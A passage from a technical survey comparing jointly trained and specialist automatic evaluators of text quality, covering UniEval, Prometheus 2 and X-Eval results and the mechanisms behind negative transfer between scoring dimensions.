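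How fair a baseline the specialists are depends on the effort and computing resources they need. Zhong and colleagues object that choosing and training a separate judge for every dimension takes a lot of effort. This applies to specialists collected from different research groups, but much less to Zhong and colleagues' own specialists, which were all trained the same way. They trained UniEval in five hours on two graphics cards. The specialists also need no more computation per text than the joint judge, which has to process each text once per question, so the main extra requirement is storage for four models.

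A better argument for the single judge is that it can score dimensions it wasn't trained on, while a set of specialists has no judge for a new dimension. When Zhong and colleagues used the sequential dialogue judge to rate whether replies were understandable, which it hadn't been trained to do, its scores correlated at 0.468 with human ratings, compared with 0.327 for the best score from USR, an earlier dialogue judge.

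The comparison on consistency, where specialists might matter most, also rests on weak evidence because SummEval's consistency ratings are close to the maximum. Zhong and colleagues also tested the consistency specialist on QAGS, a second dataset, which covers factual errors. Its Spearman correlation there was 0.575, against 0.430 for the best earlier judge. They report no QAGS results for the joint or sequential judge.

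### Dialogue, and what Zhong and colleagues concluded

Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment on dialogue, with new recipes for bad examples. For engagingness, for instance, a small chatbot saw only one sentence before replying, which made its replies dull. On Topical-Chat the Spearman correlations were:

| Training | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
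| Four specialists, each on its own dimension | 0.547 | 0.607 | 0.596 | 0.511 | 0.565 |
| Joint training | 0.512 | 0.609 | 0.563 | 0.456 | 0.535 |
| Sequential training with replay | 0.514 | 0.613 | 0.605 | 0.575 | 0.577 |

Joint training again does worse than the specialists on average, though not on coherence. The sequential judge now has a higher mean than the specialists but still does worse on naturalness, by 0.033. Its largest gain is on groundedness, from 0.511 to 0.575, but this gain depends on the coefficient, since Pearson's r falls slightly, from 0.543 to 0.536.

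Zhong and colleagues attributed the weak results of joint training to negative transfer, a loss on one dimension caused by also training on others. They singled out coherence in summaries and engagingness in dialogue. They argued that sequential training eases the problem because the model learns basic features of language before the dimensions that need more understanding. Sequential training did do better than joint training in this experiment, but the results are weaker evidence for that explanation, because the paper reports only one order for each task, and in both tasks coherence comes first, ahead of fluency or naturalness.

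The unified judge still falls below the specialists on two of the four summary dimensions. Zhong and colleagues call these losses slight, but the loss on relevance (0.037) is larger than the gain on coherence (0.029) that they present as the benefit of the unified judge.

### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Joint training of judges is now common, but few papers seem to compare a jointly trained judge with specialists for the same dimensions. Many report only averages. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), for example, chose the training data mixture for each of two judges by its average results on a group of benchmarks. An average can identify the best mixture overall, but it doesn't show whether a separate model would have done better on some task.

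The closest recent comparisons concern two judging formats: direct assessment, where a judge scores one response, and pairwise ranking, where it picks the better of two. Both formats can address the same quality, so the results are only indirect evidence about training on coherence and fluency together. The comparisons do show whether a judge gets worse at one task when it learns another.

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained judges from two open models, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B, in *Prometheus 2*. They compared judges trained on one format (direct assessment or pairwise comparison), judges trained on both, and merged judges made by combining the weights of two separately trained models. The direct-assessment figures are Pearson correlations with GPT-4's scores, not with human ratings. The pairwise figures are the percentages of human preferences that the judge reproduced.

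| Base model and training | Direct assessment | Pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, a separate judge for each format | 0.539 | 72.61 |
| Mistral, joint | 0.485 | 73.06 |
| Mistral, merged | 0.624 | 73.50 |
| Mixtral, a separate judge for each format | 0.625 | 75.36 |
| Mixtral, joint | 0.595 | 75.29 |
| Mixtral, merged | 0.670 | 79.15 |

Joint training lowered agreement on direct assessment for both models. In Kim and colleagues' averages, pairwise accuracy rose slightly for Mistral and barely changed for Mixtral, although they write that joint training lowered it. Mixtral's loss on direct assessment came entirely from MT Bench, one of three benchmarks, where the correlation fell from 0.664 to 0.560. Its correlations on the other two rose slightly.

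Merged judges scored higher than jointly trained judges on every average. The merged Mixtral judge beat the separate judges on all six benchmarks, but the merged Mistral judge scored four points lower than the pairwise specialist on HHH Alignment, a test of preferences about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

A specialist judge used outside the format it was trained on can do worse than the same model with no training as a judge. Mixtral reproduced 74.56% of the preferences without any such training, but only 64.40% after training on direct assessment alone. If Kim and colleagues had compared the joint judge only with this specialist, joint training would have appeared to improve the result by almost eleven points.

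*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), which involves much less training, gives mixed evidence. The study left a pool of LLM judges unchanged and trained only a small model to weight and combine their scores. Training this model on human preferences as well as direct scores improved pairwise accuracy on two standard datasets, for example from 63.7% to 68.2% on MT-Bench with a five-point scale. The study also tested three further sets of preferences with two scales each. In five of these six cases, the jointly trained model beat one trained only on preferences. It did not reliably beat the model trained only on direct scores, which was the strongest trained version in at least one case.

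Liu and colleagues also used a baseline that resembles the set of specialists. For each of ten combinations of dataset and scale, they took the best of six judges. Their combined judge had a higher mean Spearman correlation than this baseline (0.383 to 0.341), but it did worse in three of the ten cases. Its largest shortfall was on translations scored from 1 to 5, where it reached 0.038 and the baseline 0.141. This method somewhat favours the baseline, because they chose the best judges using the same data as the comparison. Zhong and colleagues' specialists have no such advantage, because each was trained to score a dimension chosen in advance.

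Training judges jointly on single responses and pairs helped on all six criteria tested in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026). Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues trained a separate judge for each criterion, all built on Qwen3-8B. For every response in the training data, another LLM wrote a counterpart that should receive the opposite verdict on the criterion but otherwise stay as similar as possible. One version of each judge learned only from single responses, and the joint version also learned to pick the response in each pair that met the criterion. All versions then judged single responses. The figures are macro-F1 scores, in percent.

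| Criterion | Single responses only | Merged | Joint | GPT 5.6, prompted | Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ness | 71.0 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 35.9 | 53.9 |
| Criminality | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.3 | 72.5 | 68.7 |
| Safety leakage | 88.6 | 87.1 | 89.6 | 83.7 | 75.4 |
| Hallucination | 94.9 | 90.9 | 99.6 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Tool parameters | 88.8 | 86.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| Correctness | 94.5 | 91.9 | 97.7 | 85.7 | 90.6 |
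| Mean | 87.9 | 86.6 | 90.4 | 76.1 | 78.6 |

The joint version outperforms the version trained on single responses on all six criteria, although the gain on safety leakage is within the variation between runs. Merging, the method that worked best for Kim and colleagues, does worse than training on single responses alone on four of the six. Part of the joint version's gain may come from extra data, because its pairs contain thousands of newly written responses that were not in the other version's training data.

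Zangooei and colleagues attribute the difference from Prometheus 2 to their pairs coming from the same items as the single responses, whereas they describe the Prometheus 2 pairs as a separately collected dataset. But Kim and colleagues made the Prometheus 2 pairs from the same responses they used for direct assessment, with the same instructions and criteria. A more plausible explanation is that the two responses in each of Zangooei and colleagues' pairs differ little except on the criterion.

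These judges are trained jointly across formats, but each handles a single criterion, so together they form a set of specialists. The last two columns of the table compare them with general models, each prompted for every criterion. Even the specialists trained only on single responses beat both general models on five of the six criteria. The exception was tool parameters, which concerns whether an AI agent fills in the inputs to a software tool correctly. There, both general models beat all the specialists. The general models had no training examples, so they may have scored lower partly because they draw the line on each criterion in a different place. The specialists also need relatively less storage than the four copies of T5 did, because each is a small set of weights added to one shared model.

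## Why training on several dimensions can weaken one of them

The jointly trained UniEval judge did worse than the specialist judges on all four summary dimensions, although it had the same architecture and learned from all of their examples. Zhong and colleagues called this negative transfer, a term that describes the loss but doesn't explain it. At least four mechanisms could be responsible: conflicting updates, a network too small for all the dimensions, data that favour some dimensions over others, and synthetic examples that teach two dimensions in nearly the same way. Most of the evidence comes from models that generate text, control robots or fill in tables, and only a little comes from judges.

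Findings about text generators may not apply to judges, because a generator can face trade-offs that a judge does not. A shorter answer, for example, leaves less room for reasoning. UniEval answers a separate question for each dimension, so it can in principle score both coherence and relevance correctly for any text. If joint training makes such a judge worse at one of them, the cause must lie in the network or its training.

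### Conflicting updates

A network learns by adjusting its parameters θ to reduce a loss, a number that is high when its answers are wrong. L₁(θ) is the loss on coherence examples, and L₂(θ) is the loss on consistency examples. The gradient gᵢ = ∇Lᵢ(θ) lists the slope of Lᵢ with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which Lᵢ rises fastest, so training takes a small step the opposite way. Joint training reduces L₁ + L₂, so each step changes θ by −t(g₁ + g₂), where t is the step size.

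The cosine of the angle between the gradients shows how far the two dimensions call for the same change:

cos φ = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if their cosine is negative. For a small step, the effect on the coherence loss is

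change in L₁ ≈ −t(‖g₁‖² + g₁ · g₂)

This is positive, meaning that coherence gets worse, only if cos φ is below −‖g₁‖/‖g₂‖. That requires both a negative cosine and a consistency gradient larger than the coherence gradient.

Take an invented network with two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0:

L₁ = ½(a + 1)² + ½(b + 1)²

L₂ = ½(a − 4)² + ½(b + 1)²

Both losses fall as b moves towards −1, but L₁ is lowest at a = −1 and L₂ at a = 4. The starting gradients are (1, 1) and (−4, 1), and the cosine between them is −0.51. Their sum is (−3, 2), so a step of size 0.1 moves the parameters to (0.3, −0.2).

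| | L₁ | L₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 8.500 | 9.500 |
| After a step on the summed loss | 1.165 | 7.165 | 8.330 |
| After a step with projected gradients | 0.945 | 7.342 | 8.287 |

The step lowers the sum but raises L₁ by 0.165. The slopes account for 0.100 of this rise and the curvature of the loss for the other 0.065. Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients do serious harm when they also differ greatly in size and the curvature is high. The loss with the larger gradient then improves less than its slope suggests, and the other loss worsens more.

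The last row of the table uses their remedy, PCGrad (short for "project conflicting gradients"). When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

It treats g₂ the same way and leaves gradients unchanged if they do not conflict. In the example, the projected gradients are (0.29, 1.18) and (−2.5, 2.5). Both losses now fall, although L₂ falls less than before. Yu and colleagues report gains of more than 30 percentage points on sets of reinforcement learning tasks. Gradient Vaccine, one of many variants, also adjusts gradients whose cosine is already positive, according to *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024).

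Projection can also stop training too early. In the example, the gradients are exactly opposed at every point where b = −1 and a lies between −1 and 4. PCGrad reduces both to zero there, so training could stop anywhere on that line, even though the summed loss is lowest at a = 1.5. Yu and colleagues reply that training uses small random batches, whose gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposed. With three or more dimensions, the result also depends on the order of the projections. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad needs a random order to work well, and suggests that removing the conflicting part may therefore not always be right.

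Two recent studies of language models found that one task can suffer even when the cosine between the tasks' gradients is not negative. This suggests that conflict between whole gradients is not the main cause of negative transfer.

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained small models to solve maths problems, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an accuracy of 0.535 when they rewarded accuracy alone, but only 0.359 when they rewarded all three. This happened even though the objectives' gradients rarely conflicted (the cosines between them were mostly zero or positive, and drifted towards zero during training). None of the nine established ways of weighting or combining the objectives that they tested solved the problem on this model. Accuracy fell from its peak under eight of them, and the ninth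 failed to learn the task. They did not test PCGrad. On a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, most of the same methods improved all three objectives, so the drop in accuracy does not depend on the objectives alone.

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on maths, code, question answering and creative writing. The cosine between the maths and question-answering gradients stayed near zero throughout joint training. But when they computed it separately for the network's modules, some showed consistent conflict and others consistent agreement. The whole-model cosine doesn't show this because its numerator is the sum of the modules' dot products, so −3 in one module and +3 in another add up to 0.

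Conflict in a few modules doesn't fully explain a loss either. If the dot products cancel, the formula above implies that a small step still lowers both losses. The harm must come from something the formula leaves out, and Ding and colleagues point to curvature. Suppose a model has learned maths and then trains on question answering, which changes its parameters by δ. The maths loss changes by

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

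where g is the gradient of the maths loss before the new training and H is the curvature of that loss, averaged along the path. Once maths training has nearly converged, g is small and the curvature term can dominate. A modest change in a sensitive direction can then damage maths without any conflict between gradients.

To test this, they looked for parts of the network that both domains use and that training on question answering had changed in a direction opposed to maths. Undoing the changes there, with a budget of 9.8%, recovered 57% of the lost maths accuracy and lowered the question-answering score by 0.13 points. Before the question-answering stage, the maths loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as sharply in the direction of these changes as in random directions. But the measured curvature was negative by the end of that stage, so the explanation is incomplete. Each result also comes from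 a single training run.

None of these experiments involved training a judge. Zhong and colleagues inferred negative transfer from their judges' final correlations, which cannot show whether the gradients conflicted. Anyone checking a judge for such conflict should measure gradient cosines module by module, because a whole-model cosine near zero does not rule out interference.

### Limited capacity

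A network of fixed size may be unable to represent everything that each dimension needs. As an extreme case, imagine a judge that must summarise each text in a single number and use that number for k dimensions. If every pair of dimensions correlates at q in the human ratings, the best it can do for all of them equally is to output the sum of the (standardised) ratings. That sum correlates with each dimension at

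√[(1 + (k − 1)q) / k]

The ceiling is 1 for one dimension. With closely related dimensions (q = 0.8), it falls only to 0.95 for two and 0.92 for four, but with weakly related dimensions (q = 0.2), it falls to 0.77 for two and 0.63 for four. If capacity is the problem, losses should grow with the number of dimensions, grow fastest when the dimensions are weakly related, and shrink in a larger network.

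In *TabPFN-MT*, Cureton and Armanfard (2026) found the first two patterns in a model that predicts up to five columns of a table at once. They generated artificial tables whose target columns had correlations from 0.2 to 0.8, and compared the model with a baseline that predicts one column at a time. The model's advantage tended to shrink as they added targets, and it shrank fastest at a correlation of 0.2. They attribute this to a bottleneck in the part of the network that produces the outputs.

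There are two reasons to doubt that size alone limited the joint model. First, the baseline gets a new model for every added column, so its total computing power grows while the joint model's stays fixed. Second, when Cureton and Armanfard tried nine network sizes, the best had only 8.1 million parameters, which they took as a sign that the model had enough capacity for its training data. Sharing a model across targets also didn't always hurt performance. On real tables with several targets, the joint model had the highest average accuracy of all the models tested (0.578, against 0.565 for the best set of single-target models), though not the highest F1 score.

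In UniEval, the sequentially trained judge used the same network as the jointly trained one but scored higher on all four summary dimensions. The network was therefore capable of better judgements than joint training produced, so limited capacity cannot explain the loss on coherence. It might still explain part of the loss on relevance, where the two judges scored almost the same and both scored below the specialist.

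Zhong and colleagues trained only one size of model, so their results do not show whether a larger model would lose less. In the Prometheus 2 experiments, joint training on two judging formats weakened direct assessment less in the larger Mixtral than in Mistral. The capacity explanation predicts this, but two models with different architectures are weak evidence.

The obvious remedy is a bigger network, but that takes more compute to train and run. Giving each dimension its own output layers, or head, as the jointly trained FineD-Eval does, takes less. This relieves a bottleneck at the end of the network, but updates for different dimensions can still interfere in the layers they share. Separate heads also require the list of dimensions to be set in advance. Cureton and Armanfard rejected them for this reason, since their model has to handle tables with different numbers and kinds of targets.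 With separate heads, UniEval could no longer score a new dimension from a new question.

### Unequal data, loss weights and noisy labels

In joint training, each dimension influences the judge roughly in proportion to its number of examples, its weight in the loss and the average size of its gradients. If a judge is trained on 30,000 fluency examples and 3,000 coherence examples, and everything else is equal, fluency contributes ten times as much to the total gradient, so training favours fluency where the two conflict. This imbalance would weaken the dimensions with the least data. That explanation does not fit UniEval, which had the same number of examples for every dimension.

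Wrong labels also weaken a dimension's influence. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions and gives P(Yes) = 0.5 for a text. The slope of the usual training loss with respect to the judge's raw score is P(Yes) minus the label (1 for "Yes", 0 for "No"), so a correct "Yes" label gives −0.5 and a wrong "No" gives +0.5. If a share p of the labels are wrong, the average slope is −0.5(1 − 2p), so flipping a quarter of them halves the push towards the right answer. UniEval's training data contains such errors, because harmless deletions count as bad examples for fluency.

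Of the available evidence, the study closest to the case of a text judge is *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (Wang, Xie and Nakayama, 2026). Its model scores computer-generated videos on five dimensions: visual quality, consistency over time, amount of motion, match with the text prompt, and factual consistency. For each training video and dimension, the researchers estimated self-influence, which is roughly how strongly a video affects the model's loss on that same video. A high value often means the label is wrong, but it can also mean the video is a difficult example.

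A video with high self-influence on one dimension often had low self-influence on another. When Wang and colleagues computed a single value from the total loss, many videos with a high value on one dimension looked harmless, so a filter based on the total would keep them in the training data. Of the 1% of videos with the highest self-influence on text match, 85% had the lowest possible label. People who checked examples found videos that matched much of their prompt, such as a knight riding through fog, and changed their label from 1 to 4.

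Wang and colleagues then compared several ways of training. The figures are Spearman correlations with the test labels.

| Training | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Motion | Text match | Factual consistency | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.812 | 0.736 | 0.571 | 0.506 | 0.789 | 0.683 |
| Weights based on estimated uncertainty | 0.815 | 0.742 | 0.567 | 0.496 | 0.792 | 0.682 |
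| Random weights | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.568 | 0.488 | 0.786 | 0.680 |
| Videos removed by total self-influence | 0.805 | 0.729 | 0.572 | 0.502 | 0.782 | 0.678 |
| Videos removed by self-influence on any dimension | 0.826 | 0.751 | 0.593 | 0.516 | 0.793 | 0.696 |
| Each label reweighted by its own self-influence | 0.822 | 0.742 | 0.576 | 0.525 | 0.804 | 0.694 |

Weighting whole dimensions by uncertainty left the mean correlation almost unchanged, but lowered the correlation for text match by 0.010 and slightly raised it for three other dimensions. Removing videos by their total self-influence lowered four of the five correlations. Both methods that treated the dimensions separately raised all five.

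These results show that label quality differs between dimensions and that this may not be visible in a total. They do not show that noise causes negative transfer, because Wang and colleagues did not train a specialist for each dimension, and bad text-match labels would presumably hurt a text-match specialist too. The best clue about effects across dimensions is an experiment in which people corrected labels among the top 1% for text match. The correlation for text match rose by 0.010, while the other four changed by about 0.003 or less, two up and two down. Errors in the text-match labels therefore seem to have done little harm to the other dimensions.

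Correcting labels takes human time, and removing examples leaves less data for training. In the video study, removing the top 2% on each dimension pushed performance below the starting point. Wang and colleagues couldn't include projection because PCGrad needs a separate gradient for every dimension, and they ran out of GPU memory. For an eight-billion-parameter model, one full gradient at two bytes per number takes up 16 GB, and five take up 80 GB.

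Reweighting is cheap, but it takes influence from other dimensions. Lu and Jiang derive a rule for how this works in reinforcement learning, where each output earns a weighted sum of rewards, s = λ₁r₁ + … + λ_M r_M. After a small step of size η, the average of reward m changes by about

η Cov(r_m, s) = η[λ₁ Cov(r_m, r₁) + … + λ_M Cov(r_m, r_M)]

Suppose two rewards each have variance 1 and their covariance is −0.5. If both have a weight of 0.5, each reward's covariance with the total is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so both improve. If the first reward's weight drops to 0.25 and the second's rises to 0.75, the first reward's covariance with the total becomes 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125, so the first reward declines.

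The rule covers only a single step, and it did not predict the fall in maths accuracy, which occurred even though almost no training prompts had a negative covariance. Still, raising the weight on accuracy during training to 74% of the total increased final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. A higher weight did not restore an objective that had collapsed early, as coverage of important content did in a summarisation task.

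### Synthetic examples that overlap

Developers who make training examples by damaging good texts may use nearly the same damage for two dimensions. UniEval's incoherent summaries are made by replacing one sentence with a sentence from elsewhere, and its irrelevant summaries by replacing several. A network can get most of these examples right by spotting sentences that don't belong, without learning how coherence differs from relevance. None of the rules for damaging texts produces a well-organised summary of unimportant points or a jumbled summary of important ones.

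If this mechanism is at work, each specialist should do well on the other's dimension. The relevance specialist nearly matched the coherence specialist on coherence, but the coherence specialist was somewhat weaker on relevance. After joint training, the judge's scores for the two dimensions should also resemble each other more than the human ratings do.

But overlap does not easily explain why joint training hurt coherence. If a judge can learn coherence so well from relevance examples, adding them to the coherence examples should have done little harm. The fluency and consistency examples are more likely to have caused the drop. A summary with one wrong name is labelled bad for consistency even though it may be coherent, and the judge trained only on consistency was poor at judging coherence. Training a judge on each pair of dimensions would show which combination causes the drop, but Zhong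 and colleagues report only single dimensions and all four together.

Overlap may also explain why the sequential judge did well on coherence. Zhong and colleagues credit the order of training, but relevance came last, and its examples also train the judge on coherence, so the final stage may have worked as a second round of coherence training. Repeating the experiment with consistency last would help separate the two explanations.

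The remedy is to build examples that change one dimension and hold the others fixed. Shuffling the sentences of a good summary damages coherence but keeps the content, and replacing its main points with well-connected minor details from the same article damages relevance but keeps the summary coherent. Each altered summary can then serve as a good example for one question and a bad one for the other. Zangooei and colleagues similarly used pairs of responses that differ mainly on one criterion, although they trained a separate judge for each criterion. Such examples take more work to make than random replacements, since a person or a capable LLM has to write or check many of them.

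### Replay and merging

Some remedies don't require knowing which mechanism causes the weakening. One is to replay earlier examples, which UniEval's sequential judge did with some success. But Zhong and colleagues don't report results for a sequential judge trained without replay, so the benefit might come from the order of training instead. Replay also requires keeping the old data and choosing how much of it to use.

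Ding and colleagues started with a model that had been trained on code, maths, question answering and creative writing in turn. They compared replaying all four domains with a short "refresh" on the one where performance had dropped most. The figures are benchmark scores, and the first row gives each specialist model's score in its own domain.

| Training | Maths | Code | Question answering | Creative writing | Mean |
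|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists | 66.84 | 52.67 | 63.31 | 86.24 | 67.27 |
| Joint | 64.80 | 48.61 | 62.11 | 86.97 | 65.62 |
| Sequential | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 | 64.25 |
| Sequential, then all four domains | 63.54 | 51.09 | 62.56 | 86.08 | 65.82 |
| Sequential, then maths only | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 | 66.39 |

The maths refresh recovered most of the lost maths score and had the highest mean of the single models. Replaying all four domains was better on the other three, but by 0.12 points or less. A refresh is therefore a good choice if the developer knows which domain fell. A developer who had only the mean would see a drop of about three points from the specialists to the sequential model, and would not know that nine of the twelve points lost across the four domains were in maths.

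Merging the weights of separately trained specialists avoids joint training. Each specialist must still be trained, but only the merged model needs to be stored. A common method, TIES, discards each specialist's smallest weight changes. Then, for each weight, it determines whether the remaining increases or decreases are larger in total, and averages only the changes in that direction.

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) merged two specialist models trained to operate simulated apps, one on easy tasks and one on harder ones. The merged models, the specialists and a jointly trained model were statistically indistinguishable on 168 test tasks. But that may be too few tasks to detect a real difference, and the merged models scored below the others on a measure that gives credit for partly finished tasks. The specialists' weight changes were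 nearly at right angles, with cosines of 0.06 to 0.10, so the merging methods had little shared direction to preserve and came close to plain averaging.

Merging judges beat joint training in Prometheus 2 but not in the experiments of Zangooei and colleagues. Both studies merged models trained on different judging formats, so neither tests merging a coherence specialist with a fluency specialist.

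## Letting the score on one dimension inform the score on another

Joint training links dimensions through the weights of a shared network. A judge can also link them more directly, by using its verdict on one dimension as part of the input when it scores another. This may help because good qualities tend to go together. For example, people often find an unnatural chatbot reply unengaging as well, so a verdict on naturalness is some evidence about engagingness. However, a mistake in the first verdict can carry over to the second.

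In *X-EVAL*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a judge to use its scores on some dimensions when scoring another. Prompted LLMs may do something similar without special training when they score several dimensions in one answer.

### How X-Eval works

X-Eval is a fine-tuned version of Flan-T5-large, a model with about 780 million parameters that had already been trained to follow written instructions. Liu and colleagues wanted X-Eval to score any dimension from a definition, including dimensions it wasn't trained on, so they trained it on 14 dimensions and kept 13 others for testing.

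Training had two stages. The first used four kinds of task: scoring a text, picking the better of two, ranking three, and answering a yes-or-no question about one. The second repeated these tasks but added to the input the correct verdicts on the other dimensions in the same dataset, each written as a sentence. For engagingness, a rating above the middle of the scale became "The response is interesting or presents an interesting fact", and any other rating became "The response is generic and dull".

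A new text comes without correct verdicts, so X-Eval has to produce its own:

1. A separate model converts the definition of each dimension into a vector, and X-Eval picks the dimension whose definition is most similar to that of the target. This is the helper dimension.
2. X-Eval answers a yes-or-no question about the text on the helper dimension.
3. It turns the answer into the matching sentence and adds the sentence to the input.
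4. It answers the yes-or-no question for the target dimension and calculates the score in the same way as UniEval.

This design discards a lot of information. Helper scores of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same sentence, while 0.49 and 0.51 produce opposite ones. The model is also trained with correct verdicts but afterwards uses its own, which are less reliable.

### Gains and losses on FED

To see what the second stage added, Liu and colleagues compared the full X-Eval with a version that went through only the first training stage and used no helper dimension. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of whole conversations in FED. X-Eval had no training examples for any of these six dimensions.

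| Dimension | Flan-T5 before training | Stage one only | Full X-Eval | Change from stage one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic depth | 0.377 | 0.388 | 0.583 | +0.195 |
| Likability | 0.387 | 0.324 | 0.436 | +0.112 |
| Inquisitiveness | 0.417 | 0.437 | 0.497 | +0.060 |
| Understanding | 0.394 | 0.555 | 0.588 | +0.033 |
| Flexibility | 0.424 | 0.384 | 0.324 | −0.060 |
| Informativeness | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.480 | −0.102 |
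| Mean | 0.395 | 0.445 | 0.485 | +0.040 |

The mean rose by 0.040, mostly because of topic depth. Without that dimension, the mean of the other five rose by only 0.009.

X-Eval's correlation with human judgements of informativeness fell from 0.582 after stage one to 0.480 in the full version, which moved it from ahead of G-Eval with GPT-4, a much larger model, to behind it (0.510). If the drop is more than noise in a sample of about 125 conversations, someone who wanted to catch chatbots that give empty answers would have done better to stop after stage one.

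Flan-T5's correlation with human judgements on flexibility was highest before it was trained as a judge, and each stage of training lowered the correlation.

The trade-off seen on whole conversations does not appear on single replies in FED. There, the full version did better than the stage-one version on all five dimensions that Liu and colleagues tested, including interestingness (0.421 against 0.372) and specificity (0.370 against 0.282), and the mean rose from 0.342 to 0.398.

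### Where the loss on coherence came from

On Topical-Chat, the mean rose from 0.592 to 0.605, while coherence fell from 0.642 to 0.622. The full version has more training and also receives a helper verdict. Liu and colleagues separated these two changes with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system. They kept the fully trained model and varied only the helper verdict. The first row below adds the stage-one version.

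| Training and helper verdict | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one, no verdict | 0.446 | 0.642 | 0.569 | 0.706 | 0.592 |
| Both stages, no verdict | 0.462 | 0.641 | 0.577 | 0.723 | 0.600 |
| Both stages, predicted verdict | 0.478 | 0.622 | 0.593 | 0.728 | 0.605 |
| Both stages, true verdict | 0.552 | 0.651 | 0.703 | 0.751 | 0.664 |
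| Both stages, random verdict | 0.468 | 0.601 | 0.561 | 0.628 | 0.564 |

The second stage of training barely changed X-Eval's correlation with human judgements on coherence (0.642 to 0.641). The correlation dropped when X-Eval received its own predicted verdicts on other dimensions, and rose above its earlier level when it received true verdicts instead. This suggests that the drop came from errors passed on during scoring, not from harm done by training. However, the drop is only 0.019, and the results don't include a range over repeated runs.

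In the ablation, the second stage of training accounts for 0.008 of the 0.013 rise in the mean, even without a helper verdict. Some of that 0.008 may come from additional training, since the second stage is an extra pass over the training tasks.

A predicted verdict can do harm even if it contains useful information. Suppose a judge adds its direct score for coherence to a helper verdict that has weight w, with both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Let r be the correlation of the direct score with human coherence ratings, s the correlation of the helper verdict with the same ratings, and c the correlation between the direct score and the helper verdict. The combined score then correlates with the human ratings at

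R = (r + ws) / √(1 + w² + 2wc)

In an invented example, r is 0.6, and true helper verdicts have s = 0.6 and c = 0.4. The best weight is 1, which raises the correlation from 0.60 to 0.72. Replacing the true verdicts with predictions that correlate with them at only 0.5, and whose errors are random, halves s and c to 0.3 and 0.2. Keeping the weight at 1 then gives a correlation of 0.58, which is worse than using no helper. A weight of 1/3 would give 0.63.

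X-Eval doesn't compute a weighted sum, but its second training stage may make the model similarly overconfident in the verdicts it is given, because they are all correct in that stage. Training on predicted verdicts could teach the model how far to trust them. Liu and colleagues don't report trying this, and they leave the problem of errors passing from one dimension to another to future work.

The X-Eval paper treats the result with true verdicts as an upper bound, but even a very good judge might not reach it. The true verdicts come from the same people who rated the target dimension, so they carry information about those people's general impression of the reply. X-Eval's own verdicts don't, because it derives them from text it already has. This may partly explain why true verdicts raise the result for engagingness so much, from 0.593 to 0.703.

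### What remains unknown about informativeness

The ablation does not explain the larger loss on informativeness, because Liu and colleagues ran it only on Topical-Chat. There are at least three possible explanations. X-Eval may have scored the helper dimension incorrectly. It may have scored the helper dimension correctly but used that score badly, for example by rating a chatbot as informative because it was likable. Or the second stage of training may have changed the weights in a way that directly made X-Eval worse at scoring informativeness.

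Scoring the FED conversations with the fully trained model but no helper verdict would distinguish the third explanation from the other two. If the correlation returned to about 0.58, the problem would be the helper verdict, and if it stayed near 0.48, the training. The result for coherence is a poor guide here, because X-Eval was trained on examples of coherence but was given only a definition of informativeness in dialogue.

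The choice of helper dimension can also change the result. When Liu and colleagues picked the helper at random, the mean on Topical-Chat fell to 0.592, below the 0.600 that the same model reached with no helper. Using more helpers also lowered the mean on SummEval, from 0.480 with one to 0.466 with three and 0.463 with five. Liu and colleagues suggest that additional helpers introduce more errors.

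### X-Eval against UniEval

The second stage made little difference on SummEval. The mean correlation rose from 0.476 to 0.480. Correlations fell slightly on coherence and relevance and rose slightly on consistency and fluency.

X-Eval's lead over UniEval on this dataset looks larger than it should because Liu and colleagues compare its mean of 0.480 with the 0.443 of the weaker, jointly trained UniEval. The sequentially trained UniEval reached 0.474 and was ahead of X-Eval on coherence (0.575 to 0.530) and consistency (0.446 to 0.428). X-Eval's slightly higher mean comes mainly from relevance, where it leads by 0.500 to 0.426.

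The Topical-Chat comparison also uses the jointly trained UniEval. X-Eval still has a higher mean correlation than the sequential version (0.605 to 0.577), but only because of its high correlation on groundedness. It is behind on naturalness and engagingness. Liu and colleagues suggest that groundedness benefited from Flan-T5's earlier training on tasks such as deciding whether one statement follows from another.

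### Several scores in one answer

Some trained essay scorers also let one score influence the next. *Autoregressive Score Generation for Multi-trait Essay Scoring* (2024) describes a version of T5 that writes all the scores for an essay as a single text, with the name of each trait beside its score. *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) uses a similar format with a fixed order of traits.

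A prompted LLM does the same when it lists its scores. It writes from left to right, so the probability of a list of scores s₁, …, s_k for a text x is

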